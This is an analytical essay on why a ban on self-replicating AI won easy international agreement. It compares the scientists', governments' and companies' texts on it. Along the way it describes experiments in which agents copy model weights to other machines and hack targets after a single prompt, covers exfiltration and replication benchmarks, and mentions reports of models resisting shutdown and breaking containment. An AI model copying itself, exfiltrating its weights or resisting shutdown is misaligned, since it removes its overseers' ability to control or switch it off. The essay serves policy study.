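# Why a ban on self-replicating AI won international agreement so easily, and whether that reflects real danger

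## What self-replication and a red line mean

In AI policy, self-replication means an AI system making a working copy of itself on another machine without human approval. Since 2023, scientists from China and the West, AI companies and many governments have said it should be prevented. One example is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western scientists. A red line is a limit, set in advance, that an AI system or its developer must never cross, whatever the benefit. The red line on self-replication won agreement unusually easily, and people disagree about whether that is because self-replication is very dangerous or because nobody loses anything by giving it up. That disagreement is hard to follow without knowing roughly what copying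 an AI system involves.

### What a copy consists of

The core of an AI system is a model, a program that turns inputs (such as a typed question) into outputs (such as an answer). The model's weights, a large file of numbers, store what it learned in training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of the network, which training repeatedly adjusts. Anyone who has the file can run the model and, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, modify or adapt it. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, copy and run.

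A bare model only produces output. An agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out many steps on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent plans, adapts and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Replication depends on those tools. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) notes that a language model normally has no access to its own weights, so it cannot copy them directly. An agent with access to the file system where its weights are stored could copy the file and start a new instance. An agent's opportunities to replicate therefore depend a good deal on where a company deploys it. Bengio and colleagues observe that an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities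 that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

Copying the weights file is the easy part, but it is not yet replication, because the file does nothing on its own. In the replication task of *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a working copy needed the system's code, the software packages it relies on, a complete set of weights with matching configuration files, and a running server to answer requests. All of this must be on a machine with enough memory and processing power. The copy also needs instructions, since a model with no task and no tools does nothing until it receives input.

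Researchers who measure replication split it into stages. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) counts finding the model files, obtaining the weights and getting a response from the new copy as separate milestones. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, uses a scale from 0 to 5. Level 0 is copying files within a working directory. Starting new processes on the same machine ranks higher, and spreading across a network ranks much higher. A headline about a model that "copied itself" could refer to any point in this range.

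A model can also reproduce by means other than copying its weights, but these work poorly for large models. Hintze had a small open-weight model, Qwen3-0.6B, train a successor from scratch on text that the parent generated. After about two days on a rented data-centre chip, the successor's margin over chance on standard benchmarks was roughly a third of the parent's. Copying the weights takes less computation and loses nothing. The copy still needs a host, but Hintze argues that this still counts as replication. Viruses depend on their hosts for almost everything, and no known organism builds itself from nothing.

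*How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on the legal liability of AI agents, questions whether a copy of an agent's weights is the same agent. An agent with a coherent set of goals may consist of more than its weights. It may also include stored memory, the context of its current work, or a group of sub-agents. On that view, weights that leave a company's servers are not necessarily an agent that has escaped. A red line can probably be drawn without settling this question, because a second system running somewhere nobody approved poses the same problem for its developer whether or not it is the same agent.

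Evaluators often test for autonomous replication and adaptation, which is broader than copying. It combines self-replication with the ability to obtain money and computing power and to adjust to obstacles. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also uses "exfiltration" to mean a model copying its own weights to an outside server, and reserves "adaptation" for coping with the new environment once there. A system that can copy itself may still be far from having these other abilities. For example, it might install itself on another machine but have no way to pay for the electricity.

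### Who does the copying

Discussions of self-replication often do not distinguish between a person copying a model, a model copying itself because someone told it to, and a model copying itself without being told to.

People copy AI models all the time, since every download of an open-weight model is a copy. A company that hosts its own model can monitor use, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and that the new holder can remove its safety mechanisms, build it into an agent and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Ordinary downloads have therefore already removed much of the control over open-weight models that people fear losing to self-replicating AI. The law still applies to the person or firm that chose to run the copy.

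Most experiments study copying under instruction. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, researchers gave an agent a single prompt telling it to break into a target machine and set up a copy there, and no human intervened after that. (In the runs with Claude and GPT models, the agents copied the weights of a different, open-weight model, so this was self-replication only loosely.) Outside a laboratory, the equivalent is a person deliberately releasing a self-copying agent. Casper and colleagues count the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems as one route to losing control of AI, and they mention existing projects in which agents earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running.

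Self-replicating AI gets its reputation from the case where an agent copies itself without being asked, either while doing another task or when facing shutdown. An experiment in which researchers tell a system to copy itself can show that it is able to, but showing that it would do so unprompted requires a different kind of test.

### Limits on uses and limits on behaviours

Red lines come in two main kinds. A use line limits what people may do with AI. An essay on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, gives as examples bans on mass surveillance in public spaces and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The system may well be capable of these things, but the ban applies to whoever directs it to do them. A behaviour line limits what the system itself may do, even if a user asks for it. Both kinds can cover the same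 subject. For example, a law that forbids police to run face recognition in a public square is a use line, while a requirement that a household agent never track the neighbours, whatever its owner says, is a behaviour line.

Use lines and behaviour lines call for different enforcement. *AI red lines*, a 2025 World Economic Forum article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, compares use lines to other rules on human conduct, which mostly work by penalties after the fact. Behaviour lines are closer to the rules for aircraft and nuclear plants, where the regulator can require the developer to supply evidence of safety before anyone turns the system on.

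Self-replication belongs on the behaviour side, and Russell and his co-authors list it as their first example, saying that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". The system can make copies without any user intending it to, and a fine imposed afterwards does not remove them. A person who downloads an open-weight model does not cross this line, because a human is making the copy. Limits on such copying would have to come from rules on publishing or stealing weights.

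Whether an AI agent may copy itself on a user's orders depends on how the red line is worded. If a red line on behaviour holds even against an explicit request, the agent has crossed it. The IDAIS statement, however, prohibits only copying "without explicit human approval and assistance", and a user's order looks a lot like approval. The statement doesn't specify whether only the developer's approval should count, or only that of the target machine's owner. It also covers what a system should be *able* to do, which is a third kind of limit, on capabilities. A system that could replicate but never did would break a capability line without breaking a behaviour line. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on a closed meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries, likewise refers to red lines on uses, behaviours and capabilities.

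The fear behind all these versions is that an AI could spread to many machines controlled by different people, where it would be hard to switch off. A developer can shut down a system that runs only on the developer's own servers, but Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that monitoring and server shutdowns would stop working against an AI that could replicate reliably. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), names self-replication among the possible sources of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

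Some stronger versions of this fear are open to challenge. Grey and Segerie expect competition among copies to favour those that best evade detection, much as natural selection would. Hintze replies, in effect, that selection requires variation, which exact copies lack. Copies that retrain themselves on new data could vary, a route Hintze describes but did not test. Hintze also thinks the size of today's large models would make covert spread easy to detect, but allows that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

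### Four reasons and two explanations

Four reasons come up again and again when people explain why this line was easy to agree on.

A ban on self-replication is simpler to state than most other proposed red lines, although the IDAIS wording shows that it is not entirely simple. The OECD essay contrasts self-replication with "power-seeking", another behaviour that scientists have proposed to prohibit. An agent that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless job is gaining resources, but it is hard to say when this becomes seeking power. Self-replication is easier to define because copying involves identifiable actions and outcomes. Russell and his co-authors find the same difficulty in defining prohibited advice on weapons of mass destruction, because what counts as effective help depends on the intent and knowledge of the person asking.

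Giving up self-replication would not harm any current product or military programme. Companies sell chatbots, coding assistants and agents, and the argument is that none of these needs to install itself on other machines without permission. Casper and colleagues use similar reasoning to recommend shared safety research to rival countries and companies, saying that it serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost".

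Self-replicating AI alarms the public because it reminds people of computer viruses, epidemics and science fiction, and they need no technical training to dislike the idea. Scientists use similar images. Casper and colleagues report credible fears that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

On this argument, no government claims a right to AI systems that copy themselves without permission, or has said it needs them. Governments do claim a right to watch their populations and to arm themselves, so red lines on surveillance or autonomous weapons would restrict things that states already do and intend to keep doing.

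Even if all four reasons are true, two explanations still compete over what the agreement is evidence of. The danger explanation is that the parties agreed because self-replication is gravely dangerous. On this account, scientists and officials with different interests reached the same conclusion, which gives everyone else some reason to believe it. The no-sacrifice explanation is that the parties agreed because they give up nothing by accepting the limit. They would then have signed whether the danger was large or small, so their signatures are very weak evidence of its size.

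Two of the four reasons, that the ban required no sacrifice and that nobody claimed a right to what it prohibits, fit most naturally with the account that agreement was easy because nobody had much to lose. The other two fit either account. The public could be alarmed by a real danger or by a vivid picture, and a limit can be simple to state whether or not it matters. Both accounts could be partly right, since people can lose nothing by giving up something very dangerous.

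The two explanations lead to different expectations. If danger drove the agreement, the parties should keep to the red line even when compliance becomes burdensome, and they should be nearly as willing to limit other developments they consider equally dangerous, including profitable ones. If they agreed because the ban required little of them, support should weaken once it requires more, and comparable limits that would demand sacrifices now should stall. Compliance may well prove burdensome. The OECD essay doubts that developers could prove today's language models will stay within such a line, and Russell and his co-authors want red lines to be demanding enough to force better safety engineering.

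## What scientists, companies and governments signed

Most of the signed texts on this red line require very little, so signatories gave up little by signing them. The texts also differ more than the word "agreement" suggests. Some signatories wanted a ban on self-replication, some promised to test for it, and some agreed only that it could be dangerous.

### The first wording, 2023

The earliest text is a set of voluntary commitments from seven companies, which President Biden announced in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to red-team their major new releases, which means having people deliberately attack a model to learn what harm it can do. Under the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*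 (2023), this testing had to give "significant attention" to five subjects. One was "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'". The others were weapons risks (biological, chemical and radiological), hacking, the effects of connecting models to tools, and societal harms such as bias.

A company could look for the ability, find it and release the model anyway without breaking that promise. Outsiders would also have struggled to tell whether a company had looked. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reported that the commitments had no benchmarks for judging compliance, and that the White House could not say when companies would report on their progress or when anyone would check it.

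Three months later, on 30 October 2023, Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which made part of this a legal duty. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or meant to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. The reports had to include the results of red-team tests, and the order mentioned self-replication and propagation among the subjects of those tests. Until the government issued guidance on testing, though, a company only had to hand over results from tests it had chosen to run. Covington expected few AI systems to meet the technical conditions that triggered the requirements, although agencies could widen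 those conditions.

The duty lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He revoked the whole order, so the repeal doesn't show that he objected to the replication clause in particular. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, expands government review of advanced models for national security but keeps that review voluntary and doesn't require licensing.

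On the day Biden signed his order, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code, which is also voluntary, includes self-replication among the risks that developers should attend to when they test their systems. Its wording on self-replication is nearly the same as in the White House commitments, including the quotation marks around "self-replicating", but the G7 added models that train other models.

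### The scientists' ban and what became of it

The first people to sign a text under which AI systems must not replicate were the scientists who met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Under the heading "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", they wrote that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself" without a human's explicit approval and assistance. They extended this to the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so a model that trained a successor would break the rule, as would one that copied its own weights. The words "or improve" also cover AI systems that do AI research, a much more contested matter, and ministers left those words out of their own text in Seoul two months later.

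If a user orders an AI to copy itself and then walks away, the order may count as approval, but the user has provided no assistance. On a literal reading, the scientists therefore prohibited that copying too.

The organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 25 people who signed in Beijing. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, also signed, as did the chief executives of the Chinese AI companies Zhipu AI and RealAI and the head of research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Nobody from a leading American AI company signed in Beijing, but Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the next statement in the series, in Venice that September.

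The Beijing statement is not binding, but it proposes ways to enforce it. Governments would register AI models and training runs above a certain size. They would let foreign systems into their markets only if an international audit found that the home country's rules met global standards. Developers would have to show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that their systems would not cross the red lines. On the second day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who signed nothing but, by the organisers' account, "expressed enthusiasm".

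Later meetings in the series kept the red line on replication but gave it less room. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), signed in Venice, included it by reference, saying that developers must demonstrate to their own governments that their systems will stay within red lines such as those from Beijing. It also proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model nears a red line and needs stricter checks. The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai focused on deception by AI systems, and the scientists there called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions AI must never take. The organisers' summary does not mention replication. Tsinghua University's account of the 2026 London meeting, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), does not mention it either. That account is mostly about cyberattacks and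 biological misuse, and it lists loss of control among the broader challenges to come.

This drift may reflect which problems seemed most urgent rather than how grave the danger of replication is. The London signatories expected groups with little technical skill to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and they dealt with that nearer problem first. Still, what the organisers and Tsinghua have published about the last two meetings contains no separate clause on replication.

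### What ministers signed in Seoul

Governments first took up replication together at the AI Seoul Summit. On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union endorsed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The countries included the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria. In paragraph 1.4, the ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They listed several ways this might happen, ending with "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission".

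This is weaker than the Beijing clause in several respects. For the ministers, replication is one means of evading oversight, alongside deception and getting around safeguards, and it has no line of its own. They wrote "approval or permission" where the scientists had written "approval and assistance", so a human who agrees to the copying need not take part in it. Above all, the ministers did not write that AI systems must not replicate. The verbs in the paragraph are "recognize", "note" and "acknowledge". What the ministers noted was the importance of gathering more empirical data on highly autonomous systems. What they acknowledged was the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment of such systems, including by working with developers on safeguards. (Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend.)

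The British government, which co-hosted the summit with South Korea, overstated what the countries had agreed. Its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says they have "committed to working with companies to implement appropriate safeguards", but the statement contains no such commitment on replication.

In the neighbouring paragraph, on chemical and biological weapons, the ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and a UN Security Council resolution, under which states already have obligations. They had no existing law on replication to cite, however, and they did not propose any. They planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which risks become severe, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit. That summit, held in Paris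 in February 2025, ended without agreed thresholds.

China did not sign the Seoul statement, although the British government says that Chinese officials, academics and company representatives attended the summit in person and joined the discussions on safety. *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), a report by the regulatory news service MLex, also says China was "not part of the agreements". So one of the two countries that matter most for the subject has not signed the most widely backed intergovernmental text that mentions replication. This doesn't show that China objected to the replication clause. The statement also covers innovation, energy use, intellectual property and aid to developing countries, and a government could have stayed out over any of these or for another reason. As MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes,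 China had signed the declaration from the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but that declaration doesn't mention replication.

Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed a separate agreement in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the day before the ministers finished. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds beyond which a risk "would be deemed intolerable". The commitments did not name replication, so each company could decide whether to set a threshold for it.

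### European law and Chinese frameworks

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in the summer of 2024, has the strongest legal enforcement of any text here, but its words on replication are in recital 110. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. Recital 110 lists replication among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose models, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market or public safety. Its wording comes from the G7, including the part about training other models.

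Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The voluntary Code of Practice connects this duty to replication by requiring companies that follow it to analyse the risk of losing control of their models. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample company policy based on the Code and hosted by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists self-replication among many possible causes of losing control, along with self-improvement, deception and power-seeking. A developer working from that list has to consider replication but doesn't have to promise that its model can't replicate.

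China's main texts on the subject are its AI Safety Governance Frameworks, which come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (September 2024), warns that AI might in future acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". It lists this under ethical risks, after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order. It offers only two countermeasures for ethical risks, and neither deals with copying. One is to filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and the other is to equip AI systems in key sectors with emergency controls.

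The second version, from September 2025, extended the scenario so that AI might first make a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence and only then gather resources, replicate and seek power, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the new version also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Someone could at least use these measures against a system that was copying itself.

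Neither version is binding. Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think this matters less in China than it would elsewhere, because the Chinese system tends to turn such guidance into standards quickly. Four months after the first framework, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. The acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei, so companies that strict rules could hurt were also involved in the drafting. But the second framework covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer observe that the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far has been to control political content. They also argue that the framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience. If so, the drafters were probably not just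 repeating the language of foreign summits to please foreigners.

A third version followed in September 2026. In the passages quoted and summarised by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI), TC260 discussed AI systems that speed up their own improvement, and covered industry reports of models resisting shutdown and breaking containment. Replication is not among the subjects MIRI picked out. Earlier that year, in May, China's internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. According to the Reuters report, these require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, which is broad enough to cover an agent that copies itself.

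### The Global Call and its deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, the best-known recent appeal for such limits, does not set out any specific red line, on replication or anything else. The Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The Global Call's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) puts the first signatories at more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations, and those numbers have since passed 300 and 90. Senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed as individuals. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is the only leading AI developer that signed as an organisation.

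Signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026, but did not say which lines. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported this at the time, and added that many of the signatories had already signed a statement calling for a ban on autonomous replication. The campaign mentions replication only in the answers to frequently asked questions on its website, where one of ten example red lines is a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". It cites the agreement of Chinese and American scientists in support. But it also says that it does not endorse any specific line and that its answers may not reflect every signatory's views, so signing the Global Call did not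 mean signing a ban on self-replication.

To meet the deadline, the organisers proposed that states endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, would then produce a document summarising clear and verifiable red lines. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would take up a resolution or a group of willing states would start negotiating a treaty.

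Even sympathetic experts found it easier to agree on areas of risk than on specific red lines within them. The campaign held workshops in five countries and reports that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, came up every time. The Future Society, a co-organiser of the Global Call, based its report on one of those workshops, a gathering of 76 experts. It cautions that the red lines in the report "do not represent full consensus among participants".

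The Geneva meeting was poorly suited to completing an agreement on red lines. The Dialogue's purpose, according to its United Nations programme, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, is to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Red lines were not governments' top priority either. More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand, and according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, most groups ranked safety first. Only governments put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure. The American representative spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

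By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement that the campaign wanted. In October, researchers were still calling for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, proposed that Britain use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control, and warned that it would need the support of the United States and China. The deadline is less than four weeks away, and realistic discussion is now about next year.

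### Who forbids, who tests and who only warns

The table sorts the texts by how much they demand on replication.

| Strength | Text | Who endorsed it | Content on replication | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids | IDAIS statement, Beijing, March 2024 | 25 scientists, policy experts and executives | No system should be able to copy itself without human approval and assistance | None |
| Forbids, by reference | IDAIS statement, Venice, September 2024 | Scientists and policy experts | Developers must show that systems will not cross lines such as Beijing's | None |
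| Forbids, as an example only | Global Call for AI Red Lines website | The organisers, without endorsing it | Ban on systems capable of unauthorised replication | None |
| Requires reports on tests | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | The US president | Companies report results of red-team tests, including any on replication | Binding until January 2025 |
| Requires risk assessment | EU AI Act, 2024 | The European Union | Recital names replication; articles require testing for systemic risks | Articles bind, the recital does not |
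| Promises testing | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven American companies | Red-teaming gives attention to self-replication | Voluntary |
| Recommends testing | G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | G7 leaders | Developers attend to self-replication when testing | Voluntary |
| Names it as a risk | AI Seoul Summit statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Replication as one way to evade oversight | None |
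| Names it as a risk | TC260 frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies | Replication as a step towards loss of control | None |

The bans on self-replication came from scientists, though executives of Chinese companies also signed the Beijing ban. American companies promised only to test for replication. Governments have named it as a risk and have sometimes gone well beyond that. The United States for a while required companies to report on their tests, and the European Union still requires them to assess systemic risks.

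Some of the texts in the table forbid replication and others are legally binding, but none does both.

That is a problem for the no-sacrifice explanation, at least in its simplest form. If a ban required nobody to give anything up, some government could have passed one by now and taken the credit. Perhaps governments don't bother to legislate against things that have not happened, and the Seoul ministers did want more data first. But part of the answer may be that a binding ban would require some sacrifice. The Beijing clause covers what a system is *able* to do, and researchers have already seen models set up working copies of themselves after a single instruction. A government that wrote the clause into law might find that companies in its own country were immediately in breach.

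The texts also pose a problem for the danger explanation. Agreement among many parties is good evidence when they have judged the matter separately, and these parties often had not. The White House, the G7 and the European Union used recognisably the same phrase, and the recital in the AI Act openly takes its list from earlier international work, so these are not three separate findings of danger. The people overlap as well. Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng signed both the Beijing statement and the Global Call, and MIRI lists all three among the leaders of China's own AI safety institute. China's framework is the best candidate for a separate judgement, because it treats replication in a scenario of its own and in different words. But it came out six months after the scientists had presented their red lines to Chinese officials, so they may have influenced it.

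The common wording is a real achievement, since officials in Washington, Brussels and Beijing can now refer to the same behaviour and be understood. But it doesn't show why ministers agreed to it. They could have signed paragraph 1.4 whether they feared self-replicating AI or thought it was science fiction.

The texts also give little detail on what the signatories would pay. Only the Beijing statement includes a figure. In it, the scientists called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Most of the signatories had no such budget, and the ministers in Seoul, whose governments did, set no figure.

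## Why its authors chose this line, and how the public responds

The people who proposed a red line on self-replication have been fairly open about wanting a ban that a politician could defend in one sentence and that an AI company could not yet prove it obeyed. They considered clarity and political appeal as well as danger, so their choice is weaker evidence of danger than if they had considered danger alone.

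### Easy to accept, hard to prove

Stuart Russell, who signed the Beijing statement, explained the thinking behind red lines to other AI safety researchers a few months later in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024). It is hard to ask developers to prove that a system is safe, he said, because what counts as safe depends on context and culture, so nobody can write down exactly what they have to prove. But some behaviours are so clearly unsafe that the fuzzy boundary doesn't matter, and a regulator can define those reasonably well. His examples were AI systems that replicate themselves without permission, break into other computers or advise terrorists on building biological weapons.

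Ideally, he wanted each line to be clear enough for software to detect a violation. The lines also had to be "politically defensible", because he expected companies to spend billions on lobbying and public relations against them. A company can fight a general safety law by calling it vague or bad for medical research. It would find it harder to defend in public software that copies itself onto other people's computers.

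The hardest requirement to meet is that developers show before release that a system would not cross the line, as makers of medicines and aircraft must. Russell wanted this proof, with a built-in detector and an off switch as backup. Nobody can provide it for today's large language models, because developers train them to imitate human behaviour and can't say with high confidence what a model will never do. Russell says companies reply that they cannot comply with such a rule and that it would let China take the lead. He answered that the companies had caused the problem themselves by choosing a technology about which nobody can make confident statements. He compared them to an aviation industry that gave up on aeroplanes, bred bigger and bigger birds, and lobbied to get rid of the rules because it couldn't show the regulator that the birds wouldn't eat their passengers or drop them in the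 sea.

On this account, a ban on self-replication is partly a way to change how AI is built. A developer that had to prove its model would never copy itself would need to understand the model far better than anyone does now, or build a different kind of system. Russell suggested assembling AI from parts that engineers can analyse, or building "formal oracles", which only choose the next valid step in a mathematical argument. He also favoured machines that stay uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them, but admitted that these were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT. To deal with developers who ignore the law, he proposed that computers run only programs that come with a proof their hardware can check.

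Probably no one could supply such a proof for self-replication, at least for an agent with broad access to the internet. The proof would need exact definitions of copying and permission, and it would have to hold on any machine the agent could reach. A narrower proof seems more feasible, for example that an agent has no access to its own weights.

Russell's strategy complicates the explanation that the ban won agreement because it required no sacrifice. He chose examples that were easy to accept, but he expected the industry would have to abandon its current way of building AI to comply. That is because developers would have to prove their systems comply, so a government that adopts the ban without this requirement gives up very little. The scientists who met in Venice kept the requirement, but the ministers in Seoul mentioned replication without asking any developer to prove anything.

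### Three tests for a red line

The World Economic Forum group to which Russell belonged turned these ideas into three properties that a red line should ideally have:

- **Clarity:** the behaviour is well-defined and measurable.
- **Obvious unacceptability:** a violation does severe harm and clearly goes against what society accepts.
- **Universality:** the line applies in the same way across contexts, countries and times.

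The group then listed nine possible lines and admitted that some of them fall short. Defamation law has grey areas and varies between countries, and the categories of people protected by discrimination law vary too. The line against physical attacks on humans came with a possible exception for authorised military uses. The group noted no such difficulty with self-replication and listed no exception for it. It didn't find fault with the line against breaking into computers either, but governments run their own hacking operations, so universality would probably be a problem for that line.

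Only one of these criteria, obvious unacceptability, concerns how bad the behaviour is. The other two make a line workable. A behaviour more dangerous than self-replication but harder to define, as power-seeking may be, would meet the criteria less well. They can therefore explain why self-replication comes first on both Russell's list and the group's, even if it isn't the gravest danger on either. The group did consider self-replication grave, because of the threat to human control.

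The group also wanted compliance to require much more than a filter that blocks a chatbot's forbidden answers, which a company can add fairly easily. Its demands included monitoring of the whole system, rigorous testing and enforceable accountability. It called formal proof the gold standard but allowed other approaches, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use.

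This extra demand conflicts with the rest, because people will readily sign an obvious ban, but fewer will sign once they see how much work it requires. The group didn't say how to reconcile them, and it stressed that listing a line did not mean advocating it as regulation.

### Accounts from Beijing and Seoul

When the scientists' dialogues began in 2023, the participants recommended only that someone define "clear red lines". They wanted any system that crossed one to be shut down immediately, "including all copies", according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research centre at Berkeley. That phrase suggests a practical reason for singling out replication in Beijing in March 2024, since scattered copies are hard to shut down.

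Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024) reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who signed in Beijing, found "remarkable agreement" there on the lines humanity must never cross. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) doesn't explain why the scientists chose these lines over others. It describes Chinese officials as enthusiastic about the whole statement, which covered power-seeking, deception, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as well as self-replication. FAR.AI hosted the meeting through one of its own projects, so it had an interest in reporting a warm reception.

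Some of the agreement probably comes from the way such meetings work. *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, advises organisers to have participants work together where they can agree, for example on technical questions, even if they find it harder to agree on relations between the United States and China. Russell seems to favour a similar order. In Faggella's podcast interview *Stuart Russell*, he discussed how countries might begin with principles they already agree on and take on harder problems later. This is sensible diplomacy, but it isn't surprising when people who look for something to agree on find it, and we learn less about danger from their agreement than we would from a search for the worst threat.

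Some of the testimony does mention danger. Brian Tse, head of the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, spoke at the ministers' session of the Seoul summit in May 2024. He argued that AI's future was so uncertain, and the stakes so high, that governments should apply the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious risk before the evidence is complete. He described red lines as risks "that may be intolerable to the international community", and singled out deception and autonomous replication from the five lines agreed in Beijing. The ministers' statement mentions both, but officials usually negotiate such texts before ministers arrive, so the overlap doesn't show that Tse persuaded anyone.

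These reasons come from people who proposed red lines, and the people who signed may have had others. We can't tell from Russell's talk whether a chief executive who signed in Beijing feared self-replicating AI, wanted to look responsible, or saw no reason to refuse.

### What the Global Call left out and the Athens experts passed over

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines worded it to attract signatures. When the campaign launched, some readers complained online that its text didn't mention human extinction. The organisers replied that they had hesitated over the word but deliberately left it out, because most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed a text centred on extinction. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which early feedback had suggested policymakers and the public would find more concrete.

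Another reader argued that the most important red line would be on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans, because bans on things like self-replication might do little to restrain it. The reader also asked whether the organisers had left superintelligence out of their examples to get people to sign. The organisers agreed that superintelligence mattered but said they also wanted limits on the systems that would come before it, which was why their examples included self-improvement. They didn't answer the question about signatures, but given their explanation about extinction, it is easy to suspect that signatures played a part.

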